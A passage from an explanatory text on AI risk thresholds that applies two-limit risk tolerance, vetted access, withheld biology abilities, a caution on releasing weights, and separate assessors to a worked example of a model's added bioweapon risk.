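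Vetted access would still leave 0.09 points of added risk, nine times the regulator's limit, so the benefits do not settle whether it is acceptable. Many industries use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If 0.01 points is the upper limit, the company must either add a safeguard that stops at least 90% of the remaining attempts or withhold the abilities that help attackers most.

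Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would not let such an uncertain estimate decide the question automatically. They suggest that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold could be required either to carry out deeper tests with outsiders or to notify a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. In this example, a sensible decision would be to release the model for general use, give only vetted users access to its risky biology abilities, and withhold the few most dangerous abilities until outside reviewers agree that the remaining risk is below the limit.

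The company can't use that compromise if it wants to publish the model's weights. Releasing them would save 8,000 lives a year on the central estimate but lose 30,000 on the high one, and the company couldn't take the weights back if the high estimate proved right. It should wait for better evidence.

The company would also have a strong interest in finding that its model adds 0.009 points instead of 0.9. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that none of them can easily steer the total towards the answer the company wants.
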